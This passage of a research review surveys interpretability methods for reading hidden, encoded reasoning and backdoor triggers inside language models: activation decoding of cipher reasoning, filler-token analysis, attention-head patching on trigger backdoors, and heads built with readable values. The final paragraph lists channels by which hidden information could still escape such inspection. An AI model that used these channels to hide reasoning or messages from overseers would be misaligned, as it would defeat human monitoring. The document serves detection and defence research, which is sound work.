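No published study appears to have traced steganographic content to particular attention heads, though researchers have read hidden reasoning from activations. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model to reason in a simple letter-substitution cipher, then translated its activations into the tokens those activations favoured. This recovered much of the reasoning without labelled examples and worked best in the intermediate-to-late layers.

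*Reading Between the Dots* applied a similar method to filler tokens and recovered 82–94% of the hidden intermediate values, using a language model to interpret the results. According to the paper, this method cannot detect computation in the attention patterns or in directions that don't correspond to vocabulary.

The closest work on attention heads concerns backdoors, in which a trigger phrase makes a model behave differently. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, 2026) studied three models with 1 to 24 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a particular three-word Latin phrase. They compared each real trigger with fake ones that had the same number of tokens, and patched the heads one at a time. They also identified the heads that respond when a text is naturally in French or German.

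Between three and six of the ten most important heads were the same in both cases, whereas chance would produce almost no overlap. A search for heads that behave strangely could therefore fail, because the trigger works largely through heads the model already uses for ordinary tasks. The same might be true of hidden messages, but a message can contain anything, whereas a trigger only has to select one of a few behaviours the model already has.

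*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) tested heads by replacing their attention weights with equal ones. This leaves the OV path intact, so it isolates the effect of where a head attends. In the most sensitive layers, doing this to single heads cut the backdoor's success by about 38–60%.

### Heads with readable values

All these methods try to interpret value vectors whose coordinates have no obvious meaning. In *Legible-by-Construction*, Oskin instead changed the head so that its values would be easier to read:

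$$v = \sigma(W_V\, x) \in [0, 1]$$

The function $\sigma$ maps every coordinate to a value between 0 and 1, so each can act as a detector that is off, on or somewhere in between. Two small penalties in training push the detectors to stay off most of the time and to avoid intermediate values when they respond. The output matrix has no such restriction. An earlier version forced each head's output to correspond to vocabulary items, but its values stopped varying with the text.

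Oskin trained several designs with 125 million parameters, including one with logical combinations of detectors. Under the best training settings for each design, 58–62% of the value coordinates became clear detectors, which varied with the text and were close to 0 or 1 on most tokens. In the deepest layers, the share reached 70–95%. One coordinate responded to abstract words such as "body", "mind" and "love", and another to the ends of clauses. But only about half of the detectors Oskin examined had a clear meaning.

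In most designs, accuracy on standard tests stayed close to a conventional model's. Performance fell most when every head used the simple version above. Perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, rose from 109 to between 146 and 210, depending on the penalties. Oskin trained each design only once and at one small size, so it is unclear how much performance would fall in a model people use.

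A named detector would make a planted bit easier to follow, because an investigator could see which property a head copied and from which token. Information could still pass through the attention scores, because the queries and keys are the same as in an ordinary head. The names are also based on what activates a coordinate most strongly in ordinary text, so small changes in a detector that is nominally off could still carry information, and the unrestricted output matrix could amplify them.
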